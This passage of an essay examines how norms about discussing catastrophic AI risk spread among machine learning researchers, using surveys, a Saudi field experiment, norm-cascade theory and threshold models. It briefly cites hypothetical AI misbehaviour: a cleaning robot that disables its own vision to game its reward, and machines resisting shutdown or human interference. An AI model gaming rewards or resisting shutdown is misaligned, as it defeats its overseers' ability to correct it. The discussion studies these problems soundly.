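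### What it costs to raise the subject

A researcher can know exactly what her colleagues think and still have a good reason to keep quiet. Suppose a paper on AGI risk goes to three reviewers picked at random from a field with views like those of the metasurvey's respondents. If 58% of the field thinks the subject should be a priority, the chance that all three reviewers do is about 20% (0.58 × 0.58 × 0.58). If the paper depends on catastrophe being plausible, the chance that all three find it plausible is about 5%. An author who needs every reviewer's support may sensibly write about something else, without misrepresenting her own views.

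Interviews give some idea of what researchers thought before the subject became popular. Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, emailed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and spoke to 86 of them in February and early March 2022. The invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI. Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered when AGI might arrive and whether advanced systems might fail to do what their designers intended or resist being shut down. Gates also asked the researchers what opinions their colleagues held and how they would like those opinions to change.

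Many interviewees were frustrated by public fears, which they associated with the *Terminator* films. This is indirect evidence of a social penalty for voicing concern, since a researcher who is tired of hearing about killer robots may not want to sound like someone who believes in them. But Gates also found a simpler reason for silence, which is that only about 39% had heard of AI alignment and most had not thought about what the world would look like in fifty years. In the eventual full set of 97 interviews, 30 people had not heard of alignment but accepted the basic argument for worrying about it at some point in the conversation. Their earlier silence probably came from not having encountered the argument, or not under that name, rather than from hiding a concern.

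In the full set, 41 people gave a usable answer about how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to change. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 thought AI was overhyped. If nearly half of a group wishes the rest cared more, some members may be underestimating the others. But "ethics or safety" included fairness and privacy, and the interviewer did not ask everyone this question. Gates also argued with interviewees about their objections, so agreement during the conversation is weaker evidence of what they believed beforehand.

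Some researchers have described social penalties more directly, but their accounts are anecdotes. One who had worked at a large technology company's AI lab wrote in 2022 that mentioning AGI safety there was a faux pas, even over lunch. According to this researcher, it distracted people from their work, implied that the work was harmful, and marked the speaker as belonging to an online subculture that colleagues looked down on. The researcher's group was not building anything much like AGI, and one person's memories don't show how common such reactions were. The doctoral student who told Field and colleagues in 2025 about the fear of looking like a crackpot is a second example, from a university.

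If these accounts are typical, the silence argument's third premise is doubtful. The lunch companions could find the topic rude or dislike its associations whether or not they privately thought AI was dangerous, so learning that half of them were worried would not make it polite to bring up.

### The Saudi experiment

To find out whether a mistaken belief about others holds people back, an investigator has to correct the belief and see what they do. Bursztyn and colleagues did this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly made the final decision on whether their wives took jobs. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in sessions of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. When the investigators paid participants to guess accurately how many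 others in their session agreed, about three quarters guessed too low.

The investigators then told a random half of the men how many people in their session had agreed. Finally, each man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the uninformed men, 23% chose the service, and the share was nine percentage points higher among the informed men. Among those who had underestimated the others' support, 21% of the uninformed men and about 33% of the informed men chose it. The information made no difference to the rest.

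Three to five months later, the investigators called the participants. About 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives, and about 6% had had an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of the informed men's wives had found work.

Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether men were telling the investigators what they wanted to hear. In a separate national survey of about 1,500 men, 82% agreed with the statement about women working when asked directly. Others took part in a list experiment, in which people report only how many of several positions they support, not which ones. Some lists included the statement and others did not, so the difference between the average counts estimated support without revealing anyone's answer. That estimate was 80%. The men seem to have answered the investigators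 honestly, but they badly misjudged one another's views. Those who rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives were much further off than those who discussed it often.

A later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely reproduced the underestimation but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. A group can misjudge its members on one question and not on a closely related one, so we can't tell from the metasurvey's accurate guesses about AGI whether researchers would guess accurately about extinction or a pause.

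### Running it on machine learning researchers

The same design could work with the members of several university departments or labs. They would say anonymously whether researchers ought to raise catastrophic risk in talks and papers, and earn money for accurately guessing how their colleagues answered. A randomly chosen half would then see their colleagues' actual answers in aggregate. Everyone would choose between a gift card and something that takes a little effort, such as giving a talk on the subject at the next group seminar. If pluralistic ignorance had kept people quiet, more of the informed half should choose the talk, and the increase should come from those who had guessed too low. If people were quiet because they feared reviewers elsewhere, or had never thought about the subject, learning their colleagues' opinions should make little difference. The experiment would need several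 hundred researchers, since even with 250 men in each half, the nine-point effect in Riyadh was only a little more than twice its standard error.

The metasurvey completed the first half of this design by collecting opinions and guesses, but it did not correct a random half of its respondents and then observe what they did. Neither did the AI Impacts or UCL surveys. Gates did try to change minds in interviews, but with arguments about AI rather than news about colleagues. Of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email five to six months later, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. There was no comparison group, and people may have wanted to please the interviewer. Still, these answers suggest that hearing the arguments can change some researchers' views even when nobody corrects their beliefs about their peers.

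A correction could also backfire. The Saudi men learned that almost everyone around them agreed, which made it safer to act. NLP researchers in 2022 would have learned that only 36% of their colleagues found a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible. That might have encouraged those who had guessed 10%, but those who had guessed 50% would have learned that fewer colleagues shared their view than they thought.

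## Norm entrepreneurs and the stages of a norm's spread

Between 2014 and 2022, a fairly small group of philosophers, donors and engineers tried to make AI safety a respectable subject for machine learning researchers. People like them are central to two well-known theories of how norms change, one from law and one from international relations. The metasurvey suggests that by 2022 NLP researchers already had a fair idea of what their colleagues thought about AGI, so if advocates changed the field, they probably didn't do it by correcting misperceptions about this.

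### Norms as taxes on behaviour

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1996), in *Social Norms and Social Roles*, described norms as taxes or subsidies on behaviour. In his account, people choose an option partly for its intrinsic value and partly for its effect on their reputation and self-respect. Suppose a researcher values work on long-run AI risk at 3, would gain 1 in self-respect from doing it, and expects to lose 6 in her colleagues' esteem (the numbers are invented). The total is −2, so she works on something else. If the loss of esteem fell to 3, the total would be +1 and she would take up the subject, even though she values the work itself no more than before.

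These taxes encourage preference falsification. Norms that rest on it are fragile, but each dissenter would rather someone else went first. Norm entrepreneurs try to change this by signalling their own commitment, forming coalitions and making defiance easier. Each person who abandons the old norm then makes it easier for the next, until people start to disapprove of those who still follow it. Sunstein calls this process a norm bandwagon, and he calls a rapid shift towards a new norm a norm cascade. His examples include the end of apartheid and the fall of communism, where hostility to the regimes had been widespread but mostly hidden.

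Norms can also change without any hidden dissent, because they depend on beliefs about facts. Sunstein points out that smoking norms depended heavily on whether people thought smoke harmed nonsmokers. This kind of change may fit machine learning better, since many of Gates's interviewees had never heard of AI alignment.

Sunstein defines norms more loosely than Bicchieri does, as social attitudes of approval and disapproval about what people ought to do, whether or not anyone's compliance depends on what others do. A change could therefore be a norm cascade by his definition but not by hers.

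### Emergence, cascade and internalisation

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink made Sunstein's cascade the middle stage of a norm's "life cycle". They studied norms among states, such as women's suffrage and the laws of war.

| Stage | Who acts | Main motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
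| Cascade | States that have adopted the norm, international organisations, advocacy networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Praise, censure and material incentives, which lead others to imitate |
| Internalisation | Professions and bureaucracies | Habit, with little conscious choice | Professional training and repetition |

A tipping point separates the first two stages. For example, twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country adopted women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without such pressure.

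Norm entrepreneurs need an organisational platform. Some build one for the purpose, as the founders of the Red Cross did. Others work inside an organisation that also has other goals, and its staff influence which norms it promotes. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

Entrepreneurs also have to describe the problem in terms of norms people already hold. Opponents of female genital cutting won little support while they called it "female circumcision", since many people approve of male circumcision. They won more when they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

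### From states to a profession

Much of the first stage also applies to a profession, since researchers can be persuaded and advocates of a norm need money, meeting places and a convincing description of the problem. The motives in the second stage may fit researchers better than states, because Finnemore and Sikkink took two of them, conformity and esteem, from psychological research on individuals. They acknowledge that generalising from this research to states is difficult.

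Adoption of a norm is harder to observe in a profession than among states. A state adopts suffrage by passing a law on a known date, but a researcher may show no visible sign of having come to think that colleagues ought to discuss catastrophe. A profession's membership also changes much faster than the set of states. Advocates can recruit students who share their views, so the profession's norms may change even if no established member changes their mind.

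Some members matter more than others in both settings. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A ban on land mines needed the support of countries that made them, and it may have spread partly because Britain and France decided to support it in 1997. The frontier labs are critical to limits on the pace of AI development, and thousands of professors could not make up for their absence. No single employer is as important to a norm of discussing catastrophic risk in public.

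### Money and meetings, 2014 to 2017

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a badly chosen goal. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, already knew the arguments for worrying about advanced AI when it began investigating the subject. According to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, it first asked why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with those arguments.

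In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that 37 teams, chosen from almost 300 applicants, would receive about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. The grants also supported advocates' existing platforms, such as Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which shared a £1 million award with a centre at Cambridge (University of Oxford, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, 2015).

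Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the programme and gave its reasons in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). It saw the programme as the first to fund mainstream academic work explicitly on AI safety, and hoped it would help build a field. It therefore wanted applicants to feel that applying had been a good use of their time, and worried that rejecting talented people might put them off the subject. Deep learning, the approach behind most of AI's recent advances, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. GiveWell thought this might be partly because strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn, given the long application and modest grants.

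Recipients did not have to share Bostrom's fears, so funding could bring researchers into safety work without making them advocates. Thomas Dietterich, for example, led a funded project on detecting anomalies and later criticised the framing of the AI Impacts survey.

The institute's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, tried to establish what researchers agreed on. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers drafted principles from existing reports, revised them after surveying attendees, had small groups rework them, and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. One principle was that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on AI's capabilities. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the wording but disliked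 what he saw as its implication that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists. Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement six years later, spoke about malicious use and inequality. The 90% rule produced wording that people with very different worries could support, so the principles are poor evidence that participants shared a fear of catastrophe.

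Advocates could also point to prominent researchers. In the same month, MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered a sceptic by listing ten, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, as evidence that concern about AI looked respectable. Finnemore and Sikkink would call such early adopters norm leaders.

Many of the advocates knew one another. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 applications. GiveWell disclosed that two of its analysts shared a house with the head of MIRI, which had applied for funding. Close ties make organising easier, but they also mean that several endorsements may come from one circle of friends.

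### The cleaning robot

Raising long-term risk was still awkward in 2016. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched that summer's White House symposia on AI. In the introduction to an interview with Amodei, she recalled how often researchers insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). Her organisation wanted long-term risks discussed, so she may have been especially likely to notice, but MIT Technology Review also reported in June 2016 that some AI experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming the field.

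That month Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, offered another way to talk about the subject. Their paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, presented it as the prevention of "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They wrote that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them could lead to needless speculation.

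"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an office-cleaning robot as its main example. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it would take longer (a negative side effect), or switch off its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). It needs to learn not to throw away a stray phone even though its owners can't check every decision (scalable oversight). It should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting with ways to clean (safe exploration), and habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

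Each problem leads to technical work. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for the distance *d*(*sₜ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state and its starting state. But a robot trained this way would resist every change, including those made by people. A better penalty compares the present state with the state that would have resulted had the robot done nothing. This too can fail, because a robot carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly "does nothing". A graduate student could test such penalties in a simulated room without having any opinion about superintelligence, although Bostrom's readers also fear machines that resist human interference.

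In Sunstein's terms, this framing lowered the tax on safety research. Reviewers can accept a paper on reward hacking without finding catastrophe plausible. Such a paper also appeals to engineers' existing norm that they should stop their own systems from malfunctioning. Amodei and colleagues connected their cause to that norm by making AI risk sound more ordinary, whereas campaigners against genital cutting had linked theirs to an existing norm by making the practice sound worse.

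People on both sides of the argument could welcome the paper. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Krakovna (2016), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, relevant to both near-term and long-term safety. Karnofsky (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended it on behalf of Open Philanthropy and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the funder. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) returned to the engineering approach, this time for large models, and supported it with examples from medicine and roads as well as military command centres.

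This approach made it easier to do safety research, but not necessarily to talk about extinction. It may even have made talking about extinction harder, since a researcher could now contrast serious work on accidents with speculation about superintelligence. Its effect on the amount of research is also uncertain. Silva and Oduro still found very few safety papers in 2020, four years after *Concrete Problems*, although their narrow definition may leave out some robustness work the paper encouraged.

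### Recruiting a community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how advocates sustained what they call the "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. In the abstract of a talk at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Ahmed named four activities that hold the community together: forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. Much of the community's thinking comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

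Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job building language models, while reading safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. By the time she enters the profession, she already has a reference network, in Bicchieri's sense, that approves of her concern about AI safety. Advocates planned for recruits like her. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* describes field-building as efforts to grow, shape or improve AI safety "as an intellectual community", and lists a 2023 cost-effectiveness analysis of student training programmes.

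Ahmed and colleagues are critics of the community, and they worry that it fuses its moral convictions with its claims to knowledge. Their study appeared in a journal issue which argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* discussed the issue with Ahmed and others. The four activities the study describes explain well how such a group could keep its members and place them in companies and universities, but they do not show how many outsiders it persuaded.

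### How well the stages fit

The years to 2022 mostly look like the emergence stage. Committed people tried to persuade others, and they had more than enough of the organisational platforms this stage requires. They had built some for the purpose, such as the Future of Life Institute, and worked inside others, such as Google and OpenAI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that people worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem. If so, they had weaker access to the professors they needed to persuade, despite their many platforms.

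Like the World Bank's economists, the staff of the host organisations probably favoured some norms over others. An AI company can easily employ people to study reward hacking, because the work may improve its products, but it has much less reason to promote a norm of slowing down.

The stages did not occur strictly in order. Finnemore and Sikkink place professional training in the third stage, but advocates were already using it during the first. A young safety specialist may have internalised a norm that an older colleague has never heard of. Support for safety research also rose before any cascade, increasing in the AI Impacts surveys between 2016 and 2022 while safety papers remained rare.

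The four candidate norms have reached different stages:

- **Discussing catastrophic risk seriously in public** was still emerging in 2022. It may since have begun to cascade in the frontier labs, where staff describe open internal discussion, but the academics who feared ridicule in 2025 suggest that universities are behind.
- **Reporting the possible harms of one's own research** has become an institutional requirement at some conferences. In the theory, rules often help start a cascade by making clear what counts as a violation, but they do not show that anyone has internalised the norm.
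- **Supporting limits on the pace of AI development** is still emerging. It has advocates and a good deal of sympathy, but Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, judged that the best-known call for a moratorium did nothing to slow AI's momentum.
- **Refusing or leaving work one thinks unsafe** is at most at the start of emergence, since a resignation may express only a personal moral rule.

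### Can the theory predict anything?

One objection to these labels is that they explain nothing, since a norm that spreads is said to have cascaded and one that doesn't is said to be still emerging. Finnemore and Sikkink concede much of this, writing that many norms never reach a tipping point and that scholars had no criteria for predicting when or where one would occur. They tentatively suggest, based on past cases, that tipping rarely happens before a third of states have adopted a norm.

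They review hypotheses about which norms succeed. Clear and specific norms should do better than vague ones, as should norms that resemble existing ones or that protect innocent people from bodily harm when the chain of cause and effect is short. Reporting harms should therefore spread fairly easily, because a conference can specify exactly what it wants reported. A norm about "safety" in general should spread less easily. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that even the simple definition of the field, as work to prevent or reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how its own researchers and organisations talk. Limits on the pace of development have a further disadvantage, because the causal chain from training a model to anybody's death is long and disputed. This ranking roughly matches what has happened, but the match is weak evidence because there are so many hypotheses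 to choose from.

The suffrage study offers the best reply to the sceptic because it gives a sign of a tipping point besides speed. A norm should need local advocates to take hold before the tipping point, but not afterwards. Researchers could test this on the safety papers of 2025 by tracing which came from groups that had received money from safety funders or hired graduates of the funders' training programmes. If nearly all of them did, the steep growth since 2020 would suggest energetic entrepreneurs rather than a cascade.

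## How individual thresholds add up to sudden change

Finnemore and Sikkink had no criteria for predicting when a norm would tip. Such predictions are difficult partly because of how individual decisions add up. When people's decisions depend on how many others have already acted, two groups with nearly identical opinions can behave in opposite ways, and a small push that has almost no effect on a group at one moment can transform it at the next.

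### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter defined a person's threshold as the proportion of a group that the person would have to see act before acting too. At that point, the benefits of acting start to seem greater than the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows, but he meant the model to cover many choices between two options. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than teachers with it. Doctoral students probably also have higher thresholds than professors for saying something unpopular.

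Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first window still breaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

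Chance can produce such differences. Suppose each threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common in a large city, and crowds of 100 gather at random. In 37% of crowds, nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. In another 14%, only one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half the crowds produce one rioter or none, while others may produce a large riot.

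### Resting points

Let *r*(*t*) be the share of a group acting at time *t*, and let *F*(*r*) be the share whose threshold is at or below *r*. Everyone whose threshold has been reached acts in the next period, so

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)).

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, meaning that the number of people acting equals the number willing to act at that level. *Threshold Models* (2009), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a group of ten people. Nine have thresholds of 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, and one will never act.

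| Number acting now | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number acting next | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

This group has resting points at 0, 4 and 9. If five people act, the number rises to seven, then eight, then nine. If three act, it falls to two, then one, then none. Four lasts only if nothing disturbs it, because one more participant sends the group to nine and one fewer sends it to zero. A resting point is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the group moves away. In a large group, a resting point is stable when the slope of *F* there is below one, so that each extra participant attracts less than one more, and unstable when the slope is above one. An unstable resting point is a tipping point in the exact sense, because participation above it grows without further help.

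### The same average, a different crowd

Granovetter also gave his 100 people thresholds that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. He kept the mean at 25 and varied the standard deviation, which measures how far the thresholds spread around the mean.

With a standard deviation of 12, about two people would riot on their own, and the riot settles at about four. With a standard deviation of 13, about three would riot on their own, and the number of rioters goes 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94 and then nearly 100. The riot keeps growing in the more varied crowd because, once around six people are rioting, an average of 7.2 are willing to riot, compared with only 5.7 in the less varied crowd, too few to sustain a riot of six.

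The jump comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Below this, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the spread increases. Just above it, the number jumps to nearly 100, then falls slowly towards 50 as more people have thresholds too high to be met. The crowd's average threshold is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Granovetter could find no sociological explanation for the jump, which comes from the way the thresholds add up rather than from a change in anyone's character.

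### An invented lab

A hypothetical lab, with numbers invented for illustration, has 1,000 researchers, of whom 400 are not worried about catastrophic risk and will never raise it. The other 600 are worried. Each of them loses 40 points by speaking openly if no one else does, and one point less for every 1% of the lab already speaking. Each also gains points from saying what they think, and these gains are normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

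A researcher who gains 25 points from speaking will do so once the cost has fallen to 25, which happens when 15% of the lab is speaking. Her threshold is therefore 15%. Across the 600, thresholds average 20%, and

*F*(*r*) = 0.6 × Φ((*r* − 20)/10),

where *r* is a percentage and Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Now suppose that speaking becomes slightly cheaper, perhaps because a manager stops rolling his eyes. Each point off the cost lowers every threshold by one percentage point.

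| Cost of speaking alone | Average threshold of the 600 | Would speak alone | Eventually speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20% | 14 | 23 |
| 39 | 19% | 17 | 40 |
| 38 | 18% | 22 | 600 |

The first one-point cut adds 17 speakers and the second adds 560. If people in the lab update their decisions once a week after the second cut, the number speaking goes from 40 to 48, 57, 65, 75, 88, 108, 141, 209, 368, 582 and finally 600. An observer would see slow growth for the first month or so, with most of the change coming in the last four weeks.

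No one in this lab became more worried. The jump also does not depend on pluralistic ignorance, because it would have happened even if all 1,000 people had known from the start that exactly 600 were worried. The NLP metasurvey found that researchers' average guesses about colleagues' views on AGI were roughly correct in 2022, but a cascade is possible even when such guesses are accurate. A change of belief could also have produced the same jump, if the 600 had become slightly more worried and so each gained two more points from speaking.

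The lab also shows why a public act can matter more than private persuasion. At a cost of 40, its tipping point is about 109 speakers. Suppose an advocate privately convinces 90 of the 400 unworried researchers, and their thresholds then have the same range as those of the other worried researchers. The number speaking rises from 23 to 32. If she instead gets 90 of the silent worried researchers to speak on the same day, the total reaches 113, which is past the tipping point, and the rest of the 600 worried researchers follow.

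People who leave can change the outcome for those who stay. *Threshold Models* gives an example of a group in which two thirds participate, but participation falls to zero if everyone with a threshold below one half leaves. In the invented lab at a cost of 38, 22 researchers would speak even if nobody else did. If those 22 quietly resigned before anyone had spoken, the remaining 578 worried researchers would each wait for someone else to begin. A public resignation might have the opposite effect if those who remained counted it as speaking up.

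### How much one missing person matters

Granovetter's crowd is fragile partly because its members follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people act on impulse or hesitate. In their model, when *L* per cent of the group is acting, a person with threshold *T* acts with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*m*(*T* − *L*))). With *m* set at 0.2, someone whose threshold is ten points above the current level acts 12% of the time.

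They simulated groups at Granovetter's critical point, where thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With the added randomness, all of them reached it within about 25 steps, because someone eventually acted before their threshold was met and participation could keep growing. Groups of 1,000 took about ten steps. Groups of ten stayed almost as unpredictable as before, since they had fewer people who might act on impulse.

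Randomness on this scale would also change the invented lab. All but a few of its 600 worried researchers would end up speaking even at a cost of 40, and the jump would come between costs of 42 and 43 rather than 38 and 39. So impulsive people move the tipping point but don't remove it. The prediction that similar groups can end up behaving very differently therefore applies best to a research team or a small department. In a field of many thousands, one missing instigator should matter much less.

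### Thresholds that nobody can see

Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) uses preference falsification to explain why revolutions surprise people. In its model, each person choosing which side to support in public considers her reputation, which improves with the side's popularity, and her integrity, which suffers more the further her public position is from her private one. She ignores the effect on the country because one person's support makes almost no difference to who governs. Most researchers deciding whether to speak about AI risk are in the same position.

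A simple example shows how this produces a threshold. Let *x* be a person's private preference, from 0 (fully behind the government) to 1 (fully behind the opposition), and let *S* be the share of people who publicly oppose the government. Suppose her reputation is worth the share of people who publicly take her side, and her integrity is worth how closely her public position matches her private preference. Opposing is then worth *S* + *x*, and supporting the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). She opposes once *S* reaches 1 − *x*, so if her *x* is 0.8, her threshold is 20%. If she had the same *x* but cared twice as much about integrity, she would oppose the government even if she were alone.

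These two versions of her would give the same answer in a secret ballot. An anonymous survey of AI researchers can show how many are worried, but not how much each would sacrifice to say so. If speaking required a sacrifice of 39, a visitor to the invented lab would see 40 people speaking and could not tell whether the next small change would lead ten more to speak or several hundred.

Kuran's evidence includes the Iranian Revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. In December 1978 Khomeini's aides were still looking for somewhere he could live after his French visa expired the following April. According to *COU 4*, a University of Rochester course page, Kuran later used the same reasoning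 to explain why the East European uprisings of 1989 surprised even the people who took part.

Such events look inevitable afterwards, because a revolution exposes grievances that people had been hiding, and historians can build almost any explanation from them. This is a reason for some caution about researchers' memories of having been worried for years, even when those memories are sincere. The model also doesn't imply that hidden discontent usually leads to revolution. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), which tests Kuran's model by computer simulation, treats revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. *The Logic of Revolutions* (Kuran and Romero, 2019), published three decades after Kuran's first paper on the subject, still describes revolutions as typically unforeseeable, because outsiders can't observe what drives each person's decision to protest.

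### Which contacts count

The model so far assumes that people give everyone in the group equal weight. Granovetter noted that they may give more weight to friends. In a crowd of 100 with 48 rioting, someone with a threshold of 50% stays out. But if 20 of the crowd are her friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and she counts each friend twice, she is in effect responding to 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and she joins.

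A rumour or a virus can spread through a single contact, but people often want confirmation from several sources before they join a risky movement or try an unproven technology. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) call behaviour that depends on such confirmation a complex contagion. Ties between distant parts of a network speed up rumours but can slow down complex contagions.

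In a simple model, 100 researchers form a circle, and each is in touch with the two nearest people on either side. Everyone will speak out once two contacts have. If two neighbours start, the next person along knows both of them and joins, and so on round the circle. But if one of the starters had first swapped a nearby contact for someone on the far side, the new contact would know only one person who speaks and would keep quiet. The dropped contact would also know only one, so the spread would stall on that side. Carrying the behaviour across the circle would take a "wide bridge", meaning several overlapping ties between the two sides. Such bridges can also cover long distances, and *Complex contagions* (2022) gives the example of large networks of peers on Facebook.

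If speaking about catastrophe is a complex contagion, it should spread through tightly knit teams and cross slowly between them. A doctoral student who follows one outspoken lab researcher online gets encouragement from one person, while her adviser and labmates may all discourage her. Field and colleagues found open talk in frontier labs and reticence in universities, which fits this pattern, but the difference could also arise because people who expect fast progress tend to move to the labs. Close-knit groups can also limit spread. Centola (2013) describes studies in which a moderate tendency to associate with similar people helped collective action spread, but too strong a tendency left people with too narrow a circle. Advocates who mostly know one another may convince each other quickly but fail to persuade people outside their group.

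*Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) disputes the advice to build dense clusters. If people occasionally act before enough of their contacts have, a long tie will eventually start a second outbreak in a distant part of the network, so behaviour spreads faster with long ties than without them. Whether this applies to researchers depends on how often they speak up after hearing from only one person, which nobody seems to have measured.

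### Knowing that others know

In Granovetter's model, somebody has to go first. If all 100 people in the square had a threshold of 1, they would all be eager to act but would wait forever for someone else to start. They could start together, but only if each were confident that the others were about to start too.

Chwe (1996) studied what such confidence requires. Suppose four researchers, Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev, each want to speak out only if at least three of the four do. Everyone knows who is friends with whom, but only friends know one another's thresholds. The friendships form a square, in which Ana isn't friends with Cleo and Ben isn't friends with Dev. Ana knows that she, Ben and Dev would be enough, but Ben doesn't know Dev's threshold. Ana doesn't know Cleo's, so as far as she knows, Cleo might never be willing to speak. In that case Ben could count only on Ana and would keep quiet,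 so Ana can't rely on Ben. The others reason in the same way, and all four stay silent.

In another arrangement with the same number of friendships, Ana, Ben and Cleo all know one another and Dev knows only Cleo. Each member of the trio knows that all three are willing, knows that the other two know it, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. The trio can speak together, but Dev holds back because Dev can be sure of only one colleague.

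Chwe concludes that cliques supply the common knowledge that collective action needs, and that older bandwagon models exaggerate how fragile such action is. Dense groups provide repeated encouragement, which is why they matter in Centola and Macy's account, but in Chwe's they matter because they also let people make plans that depend on one another.

How a message is delivered matters as much as its content. If a director emails each member of a lab separately to say that 60% of the staff are worried, everyone learns the figure, but no one knows whether the others have learned it too. Announcing the figure at a staff meeting makes it common knowledge. A published list of signatures that a whole field discusses can have a similar effect if people believe their colleagues have seen it.

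### Measuring thresholds before anyone acts

The main objection to threshold models is that researchers rarely measure thresholds before the event. Someone who infers them afterward from the order in which people acted can explain any outcome, because those who spoke first must have had low thresholds and those who stayed silent must have had high ones. Granovetter admitted that this was tautological. He suggested inferring thresholds in one setting, relating them to people's characteristics, and using that relationship to predict what would happen in another setting.

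In 1977, David Dozier tested a threshold model with data on when women in 23 Korean villages had first used family planning. As Granovetter reports, Dozier used 18 villages to relate the women's thresholds to their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the model did worse than standard methods. When they explained more, the model did far better, and many of its predictions were almost perfectly accurate. But this was not a real forecast, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before the period he was predicting.

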